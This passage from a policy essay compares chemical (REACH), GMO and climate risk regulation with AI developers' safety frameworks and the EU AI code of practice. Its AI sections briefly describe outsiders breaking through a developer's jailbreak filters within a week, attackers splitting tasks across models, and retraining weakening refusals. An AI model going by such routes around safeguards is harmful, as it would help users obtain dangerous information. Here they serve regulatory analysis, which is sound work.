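Many substances do no harm below a certain dose. For these, the company calculates a derived no-effect level, an exposure that people should not exceed. Suppose rats in a long study stay healthy on 500 mg of a substance per kilogram of body weight a day. By ECHA's usual defaults, the company divides this by 10 because people may be more sensitive than rats, and by 5 because some workers are more sensitive than others. The limit is therefore 10 mg per kilogram a day.

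The company then estimates people's exposure and divides it by the limit. If the result is below 1, the risk counts as adequately controlled. ECHA's *How to undertake a qualitative human health assessment* (2012) gives the example of a paint ingredient that workers spray on cars. The painters breathe in air containing 0.1 mg of it per cubic metre, against a limit of 25, so the ratio is 0.004. Their skin exposure is 6.4 mg per kilogram a day, against a limit of 10, for a ratio of 0.64. Both routes add to the amount in the body, so the company adds the two ratios, which gives a total of about 0.64.

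This estimate assumes that the painters wear gloves that keep out 90% of the substance. Without gloves, ten times as much would reach the skin, and the ratio would be 6.4. REACH allows companies to count this protection in their estimates, but they must describe it to customers in a safety data sheet.

A ratio of 0.64 means that the painters' exposure is about two-thirds of a limit that already includes a margin for error. It doesn't show how many painters will fall ill, because the calculation contains no probability. For wildlife, Annex I of REACH, *General Provisions for Assessing Substances and Preparing Chemical Safety Reports* (2006), links the size of the margin to the evidence. A company typically divides its lowest result by 1,000 if it has only short-term tests on three kinds of organism, but by 10 if it has long-term tests on all three. The EU's code of practice for AI has no such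 scale for its safety margins. A regulator could add one that lets developers use a smaller margin if they test more thoroughly.

### When any dose carries some risk

Toxicologists usually assume that even a tiny dose of a carcinogen that damages DNA adds a little risk. The company may still be able to set a derived minimal-effect level, at which the risk is very low. One way is to draw a straight line down from the tested doses. If a dose gives cancer to 10% of rats, the line gives a risk of 1 in 100,000 at one ten-thousandth of that dose. Checking a risk that low is impractical, because by the three-divided-by-*n* rule it would take about 300,000 rats without a single tumour.

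EU law does not set a tolerable level of cancer risk. ECHA's *Guidance on Information Requirements and Chemical Safety Assessment* (2016) suggests indicative tolerable lifetime risks of 1 in 100,000 for workers and 1 in 1,000,000 for the general public.

The company can divide exposure by the minimal-effect level, as it would with a no-effect level. But a footnote in the guidance says this ratio cannot establish adequate control in the legal sense, because that requires a no-effect level. The ratio can only help the company judge whether its controls are adequate, and the company has to justify them in other ways too.

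In another of ECHA's examples, a plant uses a carcinogen in closed vessels. Based on 12 air samples, the company estimates workers' exposure at 0.12 mg per cubic metre. The minimal-effect level is 2 mg per cubic metre, which gives a ratio of 0.06. The company adds that access is restricted, that staff wear protective gloves and that 32 urine samples over two years contained no trace of exposure. The urine tests matter because the company had no way to measure how much reached the skin. They are imperfect because the body eliminates half of the substance every three hours, so by the end of an eight-hour shift it retains only about a sixth of what it absorbed at the start.

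This is better evidence than the ratio alone, because an inspector who doubts the linear extrapolation from rat data can still check the vessels and the urine samples.

### From hazard to band to controls

For some harms, the company can set neither level. Section 6.5 of Annex I then requires "a qualitative assessment of the likelihood that effects are avoided" under the conditions of use the company describes. In practice, companies can meet this requirement without stating a probability. ECHA tells them to sort the hazard into a band and match the controls to that band.

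The band depends on whether a safe dose is likely to exist, how serious and lasting the harm is, and how potent the substance is. For example, a glue ingredient that can cause a skin allergy may have a dose too small to make anyone allergic, but the available tests often don't reveal it. The harm is fairly serious because people who become allergic usually stay so for life. Potency then determines the band. The ingredient belongs in the high band if animal tests or human data show that it is a strong sensitiser, meaning it causes allergy easily, and in the moderate band if it is a moderate sensitiser.

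| Band | Examples | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Irritates the skin or the eyes | Less manual work, fewer splashes, training, gloves or goggles |
| Moderate | Moderate skin sensitiser; burns the skin; irritates skin, eyes and lungs all at once | Separate the process from other work, extract fumes, expose as few staff as possible |
| High | Strong skin sensitiser; known carcinogen; fatal if inhaled | Closed equipment, restricted entry, permits for maintenance, records of near misses |

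If the glue ingredient is a strong sensitiser, the factory should handle it in closed equipment, cover any skin that might touch it and monitor workers' health. Gloves come last in ECHA's order of preference because they protect only the people who wear them properly, while a closed vessel protects everyone in the room.

The control measures that ECHA's table lists for each hazard band are suggestions. Companies should consider all the measures for their band and must show that the ones they choose are good enough. ECHA also warns that banding schemes may overlook how long or how often people are exposed, and that standard controls may not protect pregnant women or the youngest and oldest workers.

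### When nobody knows how potent it is

If the tests show that the glue ingredient causes allergies but not whether it is a strong or a moderate sensitiser, ECHA's guidance points the company to the controls for the high band. The company can move to the moderate band only if it produces evidence that the ingredient is a weaker sensitiser.

The same approach applies to chemicals that may cause inheritable genetic damage. Without data to set a level, even a chemical only suspected of causing such damage goes into the high band. The company can move the chemical to a lower band by showing that it does not reach egg or sperm cells and does not cause cancer. Annex I also requires a company that proposes further tests to record the interim controls it has put in place and those it recommends to customers while it awaits results.

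This strict default gives companies a reason to investigate. If unknown potency counted as low, a company with a worrying first result would do better not to run a second test. The default can be wasteful, because some factories will install closed equipment for a chemical that turns out to be mild. But the company is well placed to compare the cost of that equipment with the price of a test.

The default has a gap because it applies only once somebody has found the hazard. If a company has no relevant information on an effect, it must state in its report that "This information is not available" and explain why in its registration file. That statement doesn't place the chemical in a hazard band. REACH narrows the gap by requiring a standard set of tests, with more tests at higher tonnages.

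### One chemical, two bands

A substance's band also depends on who draws the bands. ECHA's third example is a metal that gives off dust when workers grind it, irritating their lungs and eyes. COSHH Essentials, a British workplace scheme, puts the metal in a moderate band, while ECHA's own table puts it in the low one.

The company in the example used the British band. It estimated that workers breathed in 0.2 mg of dust per cubic metre, twice the top of the range that the British scheme treats as achievable with good controls. The company's own criteria counted that as moderate exposure, which combined with the moderate hazard to give a "moderate" risk on its matrix. The company then improved its dust extraction from 80% to 90% effective, which halved the exposure and lowered the risk to "low".

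If the company had entered ECHA's band in the same matrix, the risk would have been "low" from the start. The company could have kept the old extractor, and its workers would have continued to breathe twice as much dust. Both schemes are respectable and nobody in the example cheated, so a regulator who accepts bands has to set the criteria for them as well as the labels. EU law does this for much of the evidence behind ECHA's table, because a separate regulation defines, for example, when a substance counts as a category 1 carcinogen.

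### Chemicals that do not go away

Some substances, including certain flame retardants, break down very slowly and build up in animals and people. Annex I states that companies cannot estimate the long-term effects of these substances, or people's long-term exposure to them, reliably enough for the usual comparison. This applies to substances that are persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic, and to those that are very persistent and very bioaccumulative, even if nobody has shown that they are toxic.

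The company must instead work out how much of the substance escapes at each stage, from manufacture to waste, and minimise those emissions. It cannot stop by showing that the ratio of exposure to the predicted no-effect level is below 1, because nobody can collect a persistent chemical from the sea if it later proves harmful. The weakness is that "minimise" has no obvious end point, so the company and the regulator can disagree about whether another filter is worth the money.

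### No data, no market

Under Article 5 of REACH, headed "No data, no market", a company may not make or sell a substance in the EU without first registering it, if registration is required. Companies that already sold chemicals when the law took effect were given time to comply, with the last deadline in May 2018. The rule makes the companies that profit from a chemical pay for gathering data on it.

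The most worrying substances are also subject to authorisation. Once the EU has put a chemical on its authorisation list and a cut-off date has passed, companies may use it only for purposes that the European Commission has authorised. An applicant can qualify by showing that it adequately controls the risk, unless the chemical is a persistent, bioaccumulative substance or a carcinogen without a no-effect level. In those cases, it must show that the benefits to society outweigh the risks and that no suitable alternative exists. A company applying to use such a carcinogen must meet this test even if it calculates a cancer risk of one in a million. Authorisations come with a review date.

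In 2016 the Commission authorised two lead-based pigments used in road markings, among other things. Sweden challenged the decision, arguing that safer alternatives existed. The EU's General Court annulled the authorisation in 2019, holding that the applicant has to prove that there is no suitable alternative and must be refused if significant doubt remains. The Commission had allowed the pigments only where nothing else would perform as well, which the court took as a strong sign that the Commission had not finished checking for alternatives. The EU's highest court upheld the annulment in 2021.

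### What companies actually submitted

REACH got companies to submit registration files, but many of the files were poor. Before registering a substance, ECHA checks that the file is complete but does not judge whether the data are adequate. It examines some files more closely later. In 2016 it made 183 new checks and sent 168 requests for missing information, according to Citeline's *ECHA Report* (2017). A study by two German agencies, which the Food Packaging Forum cites, found that only 31% of high-volume chemicals had registrations that complied with the law.

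ECHA's figures probably overstate how common gaps are, because it picks files that seem likely to have them. National Law Review reported that in 2024 ECHA made 313 checks covering 272 substances and sent companies 208 decisions demanding more data on long-term effects. That year it also followed up earlier demands for 241 substances. According to Lisam (2025), a vendor of compliance software, 70% now met the requirements, while the 30% that still fell short went to national authorities for enforcement.

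Between 2009 and early 2025, ECHA checked about 15,500 files, or 23% of all those submitted (ChemRadar's *ECHA Releases Annual Evaluation Report* (2025)). Companies that register the same substance normally submit data as a group. In 2025, ECHA inspected 13 files from companies that had left their group, and nearly all failed (ChemRadar's *ECHA Releases 2025 Annual Statistics on Chemical Evaluations*). According to a European Commission summary of ECHA's latest five-year review, files have improved overall, but many substances still await a full evaluation.

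This evidence shows that many REACH files lacked data the law required. Without those data, a company can easily choose the wrong band or miss the hazard altogether. The evidence does not show how many illnesses REACH has prevented.

The Commission had planned since 2020 to revise REACH. An internal board that reviews the quality of its proposals rejected a first version in September 2025. On 27 April 2026 the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, told the European Parliament that the Commission would not present a revision (National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026)). She argued that reopening the law would not help when industry needed certainty (Ranger's *EU REACH regulation* (2026)). The German chemical industry welcomed the decision. The Commission still plans to simplify the rules and improve enforcement, including at the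 EU's borders.

The Commission can still amend the technical annexes, and might ask for more data on chemicals that companies make in small amounts. Registration of polymers, which include most plastics, no longer appears to be under consideration. Lorusso (2026), in *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?*, thinks the rules on mixtures could still change. REACH mostly judges one substance at a time. If the car painters also used a second chemical with a similar effect and a ratio of 0.5, each chemical would pass alone, but their combined ratio would be 1.14. An extra factor for mixtures would tighten the limits to allow for this, but EU law does not yet require one.

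### The AI companies' own bands

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework that resembles ECHA's table. The company tests what a model can do, and the result determines the safeguards. In OpenAI's framework of April 2025, for example, a model has "High" biological capability if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before release. At the next level, "Critical", it needs them during development too. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels" and runs early-warning tests meant to alert it before a model reaches one.

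As with the glue ingredient, an AI company matches the controls to how harmful the model could be, without estimating how likely the harm is. But it has far more freedom in assigning the band. A chemical company has to classify its own products using criteria set by law, and the EU can impose a classification on everyone who sells the substance. An AI company writes the criteria, runs the tests, interprets the results and can change the criteria later. The EU's code largely preserves this freedom, since each company defines its own risk tiers.

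Developers have already used this freedom. Anthropic's policy once committed it to pause if a model became more capable than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that policy with one that separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to relax its requirements, under certain conditions, if a rival releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. The companies have an argument, because one cautious developer cannot prevent a catastrophe that another causes. But a paint manufacturer may not switch off its fume extraction just because a competitor has none, since the law binds both. The best reason for a regulator to set the bands is that they would then apply to every developer.

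### Do the controls work?

Specialists can measure how well most of the controls in ECHA's table work. They can sample the air before and after a factory installs an extractor, or time how long a solvent takes to get through a glove.

AI safeguards are harder to measure than protection against chemicals, because attackers look for weaknesses and tell each other what they find. In early 2025 Anthropic published tests of a system of filters on 10,000 machine-written attempts to extract dangerous information. The filters cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%, a reduction of about 95%, which is the effectiveness ECHA assigns to rubber gloves in its chemical plant example. But when Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of the system that February, four people got past all eight levels of the challenge in about a week.

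A regulator should therefore not accept "95% effective" for a filter, even if it might accept that figure for a glove. It could ask how long skilled outsiders needed to get past the filter, and require the developer to repeat the test as attackers improve. It could also follow ECHA in preferring containment to protective equipment. A filter on a public chatbot is more like protective equipment. For a model with dangerous biological skills, the closest equivalent to containment is giving only registered laboratories access to those skills.

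The problem of mixtures also arises with AI models. An attacker can plan with one model and get the forbidden details from another with weaker safeguards, yet each developer may truthfully report that its own model falls below the threshold.

### When a test is inconclusive

AI companies have sometimes followed the strict default without a law requiring it. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the safeguards for its third safety level. It had not established that the model had reached the threshold for that level, but it could no longer rule that out, as it had for earlier models. Two months later OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology while acknowledging it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

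Both decisions deserve credit, but they were relatively easy because the safeguards were ready and the companies could still release their products. The default will be much harder to follow when the next band requires safeguards that don't exist yet. An inconclusive test would then block the release, giving the company a strong incentive to interpret the test as conclusive.

A regulator could remove that choice by writing the default into the rules. If a developer's tests can't show that a model is below a band, the safeguards for that band would apply until better tests show that it is. The regulator would also have to define what evidence rules out a band. A low score is weak evidence if the testers spent only an afternoon on the test or if the model had no access to tools that real users will have. The default also needs a compulsory list of tests, or a developer could avoid the band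 by never testing for the ability.

If no proven safeguard exists for a band, regulators could start from REACH's second route to authorisation. The developer would have to show that the benefits of release outweigh the risks and that no safer option, such as a weaker model or restricted access, would provide those benefits. Permission would expire unless the regulator renewed it. Expiry doesn't help once people have downloaded model weights, which are as hard to recover as persistent chemicals, so a regulator could reasonably set a stricter band for publishing weights than for offering the same model through a website.

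An AI regulator should find it easier than ECHA did to check what companies submit. ECHA's figures imply more than 65,000 files, far too many to read closely. A small number of companies make the most capable AI models, and together they release at most a few dozen a year. Even a modest team could examine every report, and could do so before the model goes on sale if the law allowed enough time.

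## Comparison with an accepted product: genetically modified organisms

A glue maker can place an ingredient in a hazard band because toxicologists already know what a skin allergy is and how to test for it. A plant breeder who adds a bacterial gene to maize has less idea what to test for, because maize contains thousands of substances and the new gene might alter any of them. Nobody put ordinary maize through a safety assessment, but people have eaten it for thousands of years and regulators accept it. The breeder therefore tries to show that the new maize is as safe as ordinary maize, the comparator.

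Comparing the new maize with the old makes the breeder's task much smaller. The breeder doesn't have to state the risk of eating maize, only to find the differences between the two plants and explain why each difference is harmless. But the argument for safety is only as good as the search for differences, and the breeder doesn't examine any risk that the new maize shares with the old.

### From "substantial equivalence" to two statistical tests

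The approach grew out of work at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, whose biotechnology experts reached a first consensus in 1986, according to the biotechnology advocate Henry Miller (1999). In 1993 an OECD report proposed the term "substantial equivalence". If a genetically modified (GM) food was substantially equivalent to a traditional food with a record of safe use, regulators could treat the two alike. The EU at first let companies sell some such foods after only notifying the authorities. *GMO regulations and their interpretation* (Hilbeck, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) reports that in 2001 the Commission proposed ending this shortcut for GM foods. Companies now need authorisation to sell them.

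EFSA kept the comparison as its starting point and calls it a "comparative safety assessment". The company grows the GM plant in field trials beside its closest unmodified relative and several ordinary varieties. It measures nutrients, natural toxins, growth and other characteristics, then runs two tests on each one (Dolezel, Miklau and colleagues, 2025, *Complexity Meets Risk*). The difference test checks whether the GM plant differs from its relative, and the equivalence test checks whether the GM plant falls within the natural variation among the ordinary varieties.

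Suppose ordinary soybeans contain between 17% and 23% oil. The GM soybean's unmodified relative contains 20%, and the GM soybean measures 21% in the trial, give or take half a point. The GM soybean is different from its relative, since 20% lies outside its range of 20.5% to 21.5%, but it is also equivalent to ordinary soybeans, because that whole range lies between 17% and 23%. Now suppose the company grew only a few plants, so the margin of error is 4 points and the range becomes 17% to 25%. The company can no longer find a difference, but it can't establish equivalence either, because the true figure might be above 23%.

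A sloppy trial makes it easier for a company to pass the difference test and harder to pass the equivalence test. The equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the company, while the difference test leaves it with whoever suspects a problem. An AI regulator should remember this when a developer reports "no significant difference" between two models.

### An insect-resistant maize in six steps

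To assess environmental risk, a company has to do more than compare plants. The EU's Directive 2001/18/EC requires a six-step risk assessment, set out in its Annex II, *Principles for the Environmental Risk Assessment*. The *Commission Decision establishing guidance notes supplementing Annex II to Directive 2001/18/EC* (2002) explains the steps. Suppose a company wants European farmers to grow maize with a gene from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt). The gene makes the plant produce a protein that kills stem-boring caterpillars.

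In step 1 the company compares the GM maize with unmodified maize and must list every harm that the changes could cause, even those that seem unlikely. This company lists two. First, pollen containing the toxin could land on wild plants where the caterpillars of a protected butterfly feed. The OECD's *Consensus Document on Environmental Considerations for Risk/safety Assessment* (2023) also uses this kind of harm as an example. Second, the gene could spread to wild relatives of maize, which might then resist insects and crowd out other plants.

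In step 2 the company assumes that each harm happens and grades how bad it would be. The 2002 notes illustrate the four grades roughly as follows.

| Grade | Consequences for other species |
|---|---|
| High | Significant changes in numbers, which may affect endangered or beneficial species; recovery slow or doubtful |
| Moderate | Significant changes in population density, but no species wiped out and no significant effect on endangered or beneficial ones |
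| Low | Minor changes, only in species that are neither endangered nor beneficial |
| Negligible | No significant change in any population |

A serious decline in a protected butterfly would be "high".

Step 3 uses the same four words for likelihood. The likelihood of harm to the butterfly depends on how close its food plants grow to the fields, how much toxin the pollen contains, and whether the caterpillars are feeding when the maize sheds it. The company might choose "low". It could call the spread of the gene "negligible" in most of Europe, where maize has almost no wild relatives. Oilseed rape crosses with wild turnip, so the same gene in that crop might deserve a much higher grade. The European Commission thought in 2002 that companies probably could not quantify these likelihoods, and its notes don't define the four words.

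In step 4 the company combines its grades for consequence and likelihood, but the notes include no grid for doing so. According to the notes, a high consequence with a negligible likelihood could be rated anywhere from high to negligible risk, depending on the circumstances and the weight the company gives each factor. The company has to justify those weights in writing. This avoids the false arithmetic of a risk matrix, but two honest companies could reach different answers. For the butterfly, the company in this case settles on "moderate".

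In step 5, the company plans how to reduce the risk. The notes advise changing the product first, so the company might look for a version of the gene that puts less toxin in the pollen. If that fails, the company could forbid planting within, say, 20 metres of a nature reserve. It must also state how much the measure is likely to reduce the risk. In step 6, it judges the remaining overall risk, including any build-up of effects with other GM crops, and proposes what to monitor after the maize goes on sale.

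Since a 2018 amendment to Annex II, companies have had to use numbers in their grading where possible and, if they use a word, explain the scale of effect it represents. "Low" might then mean that the toxin kills fewer than 1 in 100 of the reserve's caterpillars, which an ecologist could check. The EU's AI code has no such rule for "moderate", and regulators could copy the GMO rule almost word for word.

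### Watching the fields afterwards

Field trials last a few seasons, but some effects take much longer to appear. The 2002 notes give the example of GM trees that become invasive only after several generations. The EU therefore requires companies to monitor GM crops after approval. Part of this monitoring checks specific predictions from the assessment, such as whether the butterfly's population declines near the maize. The rest, called general surveillance, is meant to detect effects nobody predicted. Regulators can reopen the assessment and change the conditions of sale in response to new findings.

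General surveillance is a sensible way to look for harms that comparison misses, but in practice it has been weak. MON 810, a Bt maize grown mainly in Spain, is the only GM crop that EU farmers have planted on a large scale for many years. Its developer relied heavily on questionnaires to about 250 farmers a year. EFSA saw no sign of harm in the reports but repeatedly criticised the methods. Even if none of 250 farmers notices a problem, the three-divided-by-*n* rule implies that a problem could still affect about 1 farm in 80. The questionnaires could also miss harm to wildlife such as butterflies, which farmers have little reason to count.

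Monitoring what people eat is even harder. The FDA knew which American patients took natalizumab, but nobody knows how much GM soya each person has eaten, because it is in many processed foods. If GM soya slightly raised the rate of a common illness, doctors would have no obvious unexposed group for comparison.

### How different is too different?

Erik Millstone, Eric Brunner and Sue Mayer attacked substantial equivalence in *Nature* on 7 October 1999, starting the public dispute that Charlene Porter covered in *Need for Testing of Bioengineered Foods Debated*. They objected mainly that nobody had defined how far a GM food could differ from an ordinary one before it stopped being substantially equivalent. They called the concept pseudo-scientific, a commercial and political judgement presented as science. They also argued that a food's chemical make-up does not reliably predict its effects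 on the body, and wanted GM foods to undergo biological and toxicological tests.

Miller replied that the three had misunderstood the term and seemed unaware of the existing standards for new foods. Other defenders pointed out that expert committees already considered toxicology and allergies case by case, so equivalence was never the whole assessment. That correction is fair, but it doesn't establish how much difference is too much.

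EFSA's equivalence test gives a partial answer, because it uses ordinary varieties to set a range. But Dolezel and colleagues, who work for the Austrian and German environment agencies, object that nobody has set safety limits for interpreting a result outside that range. Whenever companies argued that such a difference fell within established natural variability and did not affect food safety, EFSA accepted the argument, and no difference has led to further tests. Seeds from a soybean altered to contain more oleic acid differed significantly from the comparator in 51 characteristics. Many of those differences may follow from the intended change, since a seed with more of one fatty acid has less of others. Still, if no result ever leads to another test, the comparison begins to look like a formality.

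Hilbeck and colleagues, several of whom belong to a scientists' network that is sceptical of GM crops, go further and argue that EFSA uses the comparison as a filter and gives plants that pass only a narrow risk assessment. They also found that eight of the ten publications EFSA cited for its way of formulating the problem had authors from industry. In their view, deciding how much similarity is enough is a policy choice that the Commission should make after consulting everyone concerned, and one can accept this without sharing their doubts about the crops.

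They also cite a comparison from outside genetic engineering that went badly wrong. From the mid-1980s British officials reassured the public about BSE, or mad cow disease, by comparing it to scrapie, a similar and familiar disease of sheep that was not known to harm people. In March 1996 the government acknowledged that BSE, unlike scrapie, had probably infected humans.

GM food has a much better record than BSE. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found no substantiated evidence that the GM crops on sale were riskier to eat than conventional ones. But they also found that weeds resistant to the herbicide glyphosate had become a major problem for farmers. Laboratory analysis of herbicide-tolerant soybeans could not have revealed this, because the problem came from farmers spraying the same chemical over vast areas year after year. The 2002 notes sensibly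 include questions for companies about changes in farming practice. Some of the harm from AI models may also come from how millions of people use them.

### Twenty edits per genome

The EU now defines equivalence numerically for plants made with certain newer methods, mainly gene editing. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) became law on 17 June. It entered into force on 16 July, with a two-year implementation period (Brunton, 2026, *EU approves New Genomic Techniques for plants*). Until that period ends, these plants count as GMOs. Afterwards, authorities will treat "category 1" plants like conventional ones, with no GMO risk assessment, while "category 2" plants will still need assessment and authorisation.

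Category 1 limits the size and number of changes to the plant's DNA. An edit may insert or replace at most 20 nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA, but may delete any number. A developer may make at most three such edits in each stretch of DNA that codes for a protein. The developer may also insert longer sequences from plants that breeders could cross with the crop, provided that the insertion doesn't disrupt an existing gene in a way unknown in breeding. The total may not exceed 20 changes per basic set of chromosomes (the monoploid genome). Bread wheat has six sets, so it may have three times as many changes as a crop with two.

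These numbers are a proxy, which lawmakers wanted to reflect the changes that scientists observe in nature and in conventional breeding. Critics object that one can't tell from the number of edits what the edits do. A single changed DNA letter causes sickle-cell disease in people, for example. Dolezel and colleagues point to edits of plant transcription factors, proteins that switch many other genes on or off. The French food safety agency ANSES questioned the scientific basis of the limits in an earlier draft.

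EFSA replied in 2024 that plants with such changes already arise through natural mutation and ordinary breeding, so the potential risks are similar. Breeders have also used radiation and chemicals for decades, without a GMO assessment, to cause far more mutations than these limits allow. That seems a good reason to treat the two kinds of plant alike, but not to assume that either is harmless. The limits are a reasonable test of whether breeders could have produced the plant anyway. The lawmakers evidently saw that function matters too, because they excluded plants designed to tolerate herbicides or make a known insecticide from category 1, however few edits they have.

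Developers must show that a plant meets the criteria for equivalence, and an authority must verify this before anyone plants it outdoors or sells it.

### "Similarly safe or safer" AI models

Appendix 2 of the EU's AI code applies the same idea to models. If a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a particular risk, the company may skip some duties, such as using independent outside evaluators for that risk. It also does not have to publish summaries of its framework and model report, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains. Unlike the plant breeder, the company decides for itself whether its model meets this standard.

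A reference model has to meet three conditions. It must have gone on the market before the code was published in July 2025, or have passed the full risk assessment, with a report to the AI Office. The company must know enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards, which is presumed under the code if the company built the model. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to think the model's risks are unacceptable.

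The first condition resembles a history of safe use, but the history can be much shorter. A model released in June 2025 can qualify even if nobody assessed it under the code. A few months without incident are weak evidence about the risk of rare catastrophes. People had eaten soybeans for many generations before anyone used them as a comparator, while some AI models had been public for only weeks.

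The new model must then pass three tests of its own:

- The company does not reasonably foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error, on every relevant "light-weight" benchmark, meaning a quick and cheap test. The company may disregard small gains in ability that do not materially increase the risk.
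- The company knows of no difference in design, abilities, behaviour or safeguards that it could reasonably foresee materially increasing the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds for concern.

The company must also leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors and gaps in its knowledge of the reference. If the reference later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped.

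These criteria are stricter than the old idea of substantial equivalence because they cover safeguards and possible routes to harm as well as measured similarity. Their weak point is the benchmarks. If both models answer every question correctly, they get equal scores even though one may be far more capable. The company also chooses which benchmarks are relevant. A regulator could require benchmarks hard enough that neither model comes near the maximum, and could set the permitted gap in scores before the company runs them.

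### Five per cent at a time

Comparison has another weakness when each new product becomes the comparator for the next. Suppose a rule lets each new model be 5% riskier than the one before. If the original model's risk is 1, the next model's may be 1.05 and the one after that 1.05 × 1.05, or about 1.10. After ten steps the risk may reach 1.05¹⁰, or about 1.63, and after fifteen it may be more than double the original, even though every company has obeyed the rule.

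Drug researchers call this problem "biocreep", and something like it has happened with medical devices. The FDA clears many devices because they are substantially equivalent to earlier ones, which may have been cleared the same way. DePuy's ASR XL metal-on-metal hip reached American patients without a clinical trial, through a chain of predecessors that researchers later traced back more than five decades. The company recalled it in 2010 because too many of the hips were failing.

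GMO rules leave some room for drift too. The OECD notes that in some countries the comparator may itself be a GM plant. Under the EU's new law, a breeder may cross two category 1 plants without a new check. If each parent has the maximum number of edits, some of their descendants could exceed the limit. Lawmakers accept this because conventional breeders also combine mutations by crossing plants, but regulators can then learn little about the later plant from the original count.

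The AI code requires a newer reference model to have completed the full assessment, so on the natural reading a model that skipped parts of it can't become the reference for the next one. But risk could still rise from one reference model to the next, because a company could put a slightly riskier model through the full assessment, accept it under its own criteria, and use it as the new reference.

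The simplest remedy is to keep the original comparator. If the regulator compares every model with the first one and still allows 5%, the tenth can be at most 5% worse. If it compares each model with the one before it, it would have to cut the allowance to about 0.49% per step to keep the same overall limit.

No developer could measure a step that small, and even a 5% step is difficult to measure. Suppose a model completes 30% of a set of dangerous laboratory-planning tasks, and each successor completes 5% more than the last. The next model completes 31.5%, and after ten steps the figure is about 49%. If each model gets a different random sample of 100 tasks, chance alone can easily put two equally capable models 13 points apart, so a 1.5-point rise would be undetectable. Reducing that margin to 1.5 points would take more than 7,000 tasks per model, though fewer if both models tried the same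 ones. The 19-point gap between the first model and the last, however, would be detectable even with 100 tasks. Comparing every model with the same fixed comparator therefore makes drift much easier to detect, as well as limiting it.

### When the new model can do something new

Comparison works best when the new product is nearly the same as the accepted one. *Safety assessment of genetically modified plants with deliberately altered composition* explains that EFSA's guidance calls for a comprehensive assessment of the plant itself when a GM plant has no suitable comparator. More such plants are coming, and Dolezel and colleagues discuss one example, a tomato that scientists would create by editing a wild plant into a crop in a single step. EFSA suggested assessing it on its own or against several comparators, but had not decided which ones to use.

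An AI model with a new ability raises the same problem. Suppose the reference model can't complete any of the steps in an attack on a company's network without help, and its successor can complete 40% of them. Comparing the models shows that they differ, but not whether 40% is acceptable. The developer has to work out what an attacker could do with that ability and which safeguards would prevent it, as if there were no earlier model.

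The company may also fail to notice the new ability, because its benchmarks test what the old model could do. The code excludes a model from the exemption if the company foresees a materially different way for it to cause harm, but that depends on somebody thinking of it. A regulator could reasonably require open-ended testing, with the tools real users will have, before a company claims two models are similar.

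A developer could instead compare people who use the new model with people who have only textbooks and a search engine. This comparison works even for a new ability, because it measures how much the model adds to what people could already do. But developers may want to count their rivals' models among the tools people already have, which would make the comparator drift again. If every company adds only a little to the help that the others already provide, each can truthfully report a small increase while the total help keeps growing. The regulator would need to limit the comparison group to tools available on a fixed date.

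Comparison can save a lot of work when the change is small, such as a cheaper version of an existing model or an update that improves its writing style. The developer would still need to repeat the attacks on the safeguards, because further training can weaken a model's refusals even when its scores on biology and hacking tests stay the same.

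## Scenarios and stress tests: climate

A developer can compare a new AI model with an old one, but climate scientists have no other Earth that has already warmed by 3°C, so they describe possible futures, called scenarios, and work out how each would affect crops, coasts and cities. A scenario can be useful even without a probability.

Scientific bodies do most of the work on climate scenarios, and companies don't have to prove anything to them. Regulators can learn from how the best known of these bodies, the United Nations' Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), words uncertainty in its reviews of climate research. Examples of firms that must make a case to a regulator are British banks and insurers, which have to test their business against climate scenarios, and companies that build nuclear power stations by the sea.

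### Two scales and a rule for choosing between them

The IPCC's working groups used to express uncertainty in different ways. The physical scientists mostly gave likelihoods, while the group studying impacts used a mix of likelihoods and confidence levels, according to the IPCC's *Annex A* (2010). The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gave all the groups common rules.

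Confidence describes how well founded a finding is. Authors grade the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then choose one of five levels from "very low" to "very high". Confidence is not a probability. Scientists may be highly confident that a glacier will shrink without being able to say by how much.

The likelihood scale expresses probabilities in words. "Likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%, with matching terms for low probabilities. Which scale authors may use depends on how much they know.

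| What the authors know | What they may report |
|---|---|
| The processes are poorly understood | Only the grades for evidence and agreement |
| The direction of a change, but not its size | Confidence, where possible |
| The size to within a factor of ten | Confidence, where possible |
| A range | A likelihood for that range, or else only confidence |
| The probability of an event | A likelihood, if confidence is high or very high |
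| A full probability distribution | The distribution or its percentiles, on the same condition |

If a developer's tests show that a model helps novices plan virus experiments, but not how much it helps, the developer would have to stop at the second row under these rules. Under the EU's code of practice, the developer can write "unlikely" anyway. Mastrandrea and colleagues also forbid authors to write "about as likely as not" when they don't know how likely something is. At every level, authors must publish a "traceable account" of the evidence and how they judged it.

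An AI regulator could adopt the table but would need a finer likelihood scale. The IPCC's lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers probabilities from 0 to 1%. A developer could truthfully use it to describe a catastrophe with a 1-in-100 chance of happening each year, which is a hundred times the yearly risk of death that British nuclear regulators consider unacceptable for a member of the public.

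### How people read "very likely"

In 2009 the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested the likelihood words by giving volunteers sentences from an IPCC report and asking what probability each one conveyed. The volunteers took "very likely" to mean well under 90% and "very unlikely" to mean well over 10%, even when they could look up the official definitions. Their answers also varied with their views on climate change. In 2014 Budescu's team reported the same shift towards 50% in 24 countries and 17 languages.

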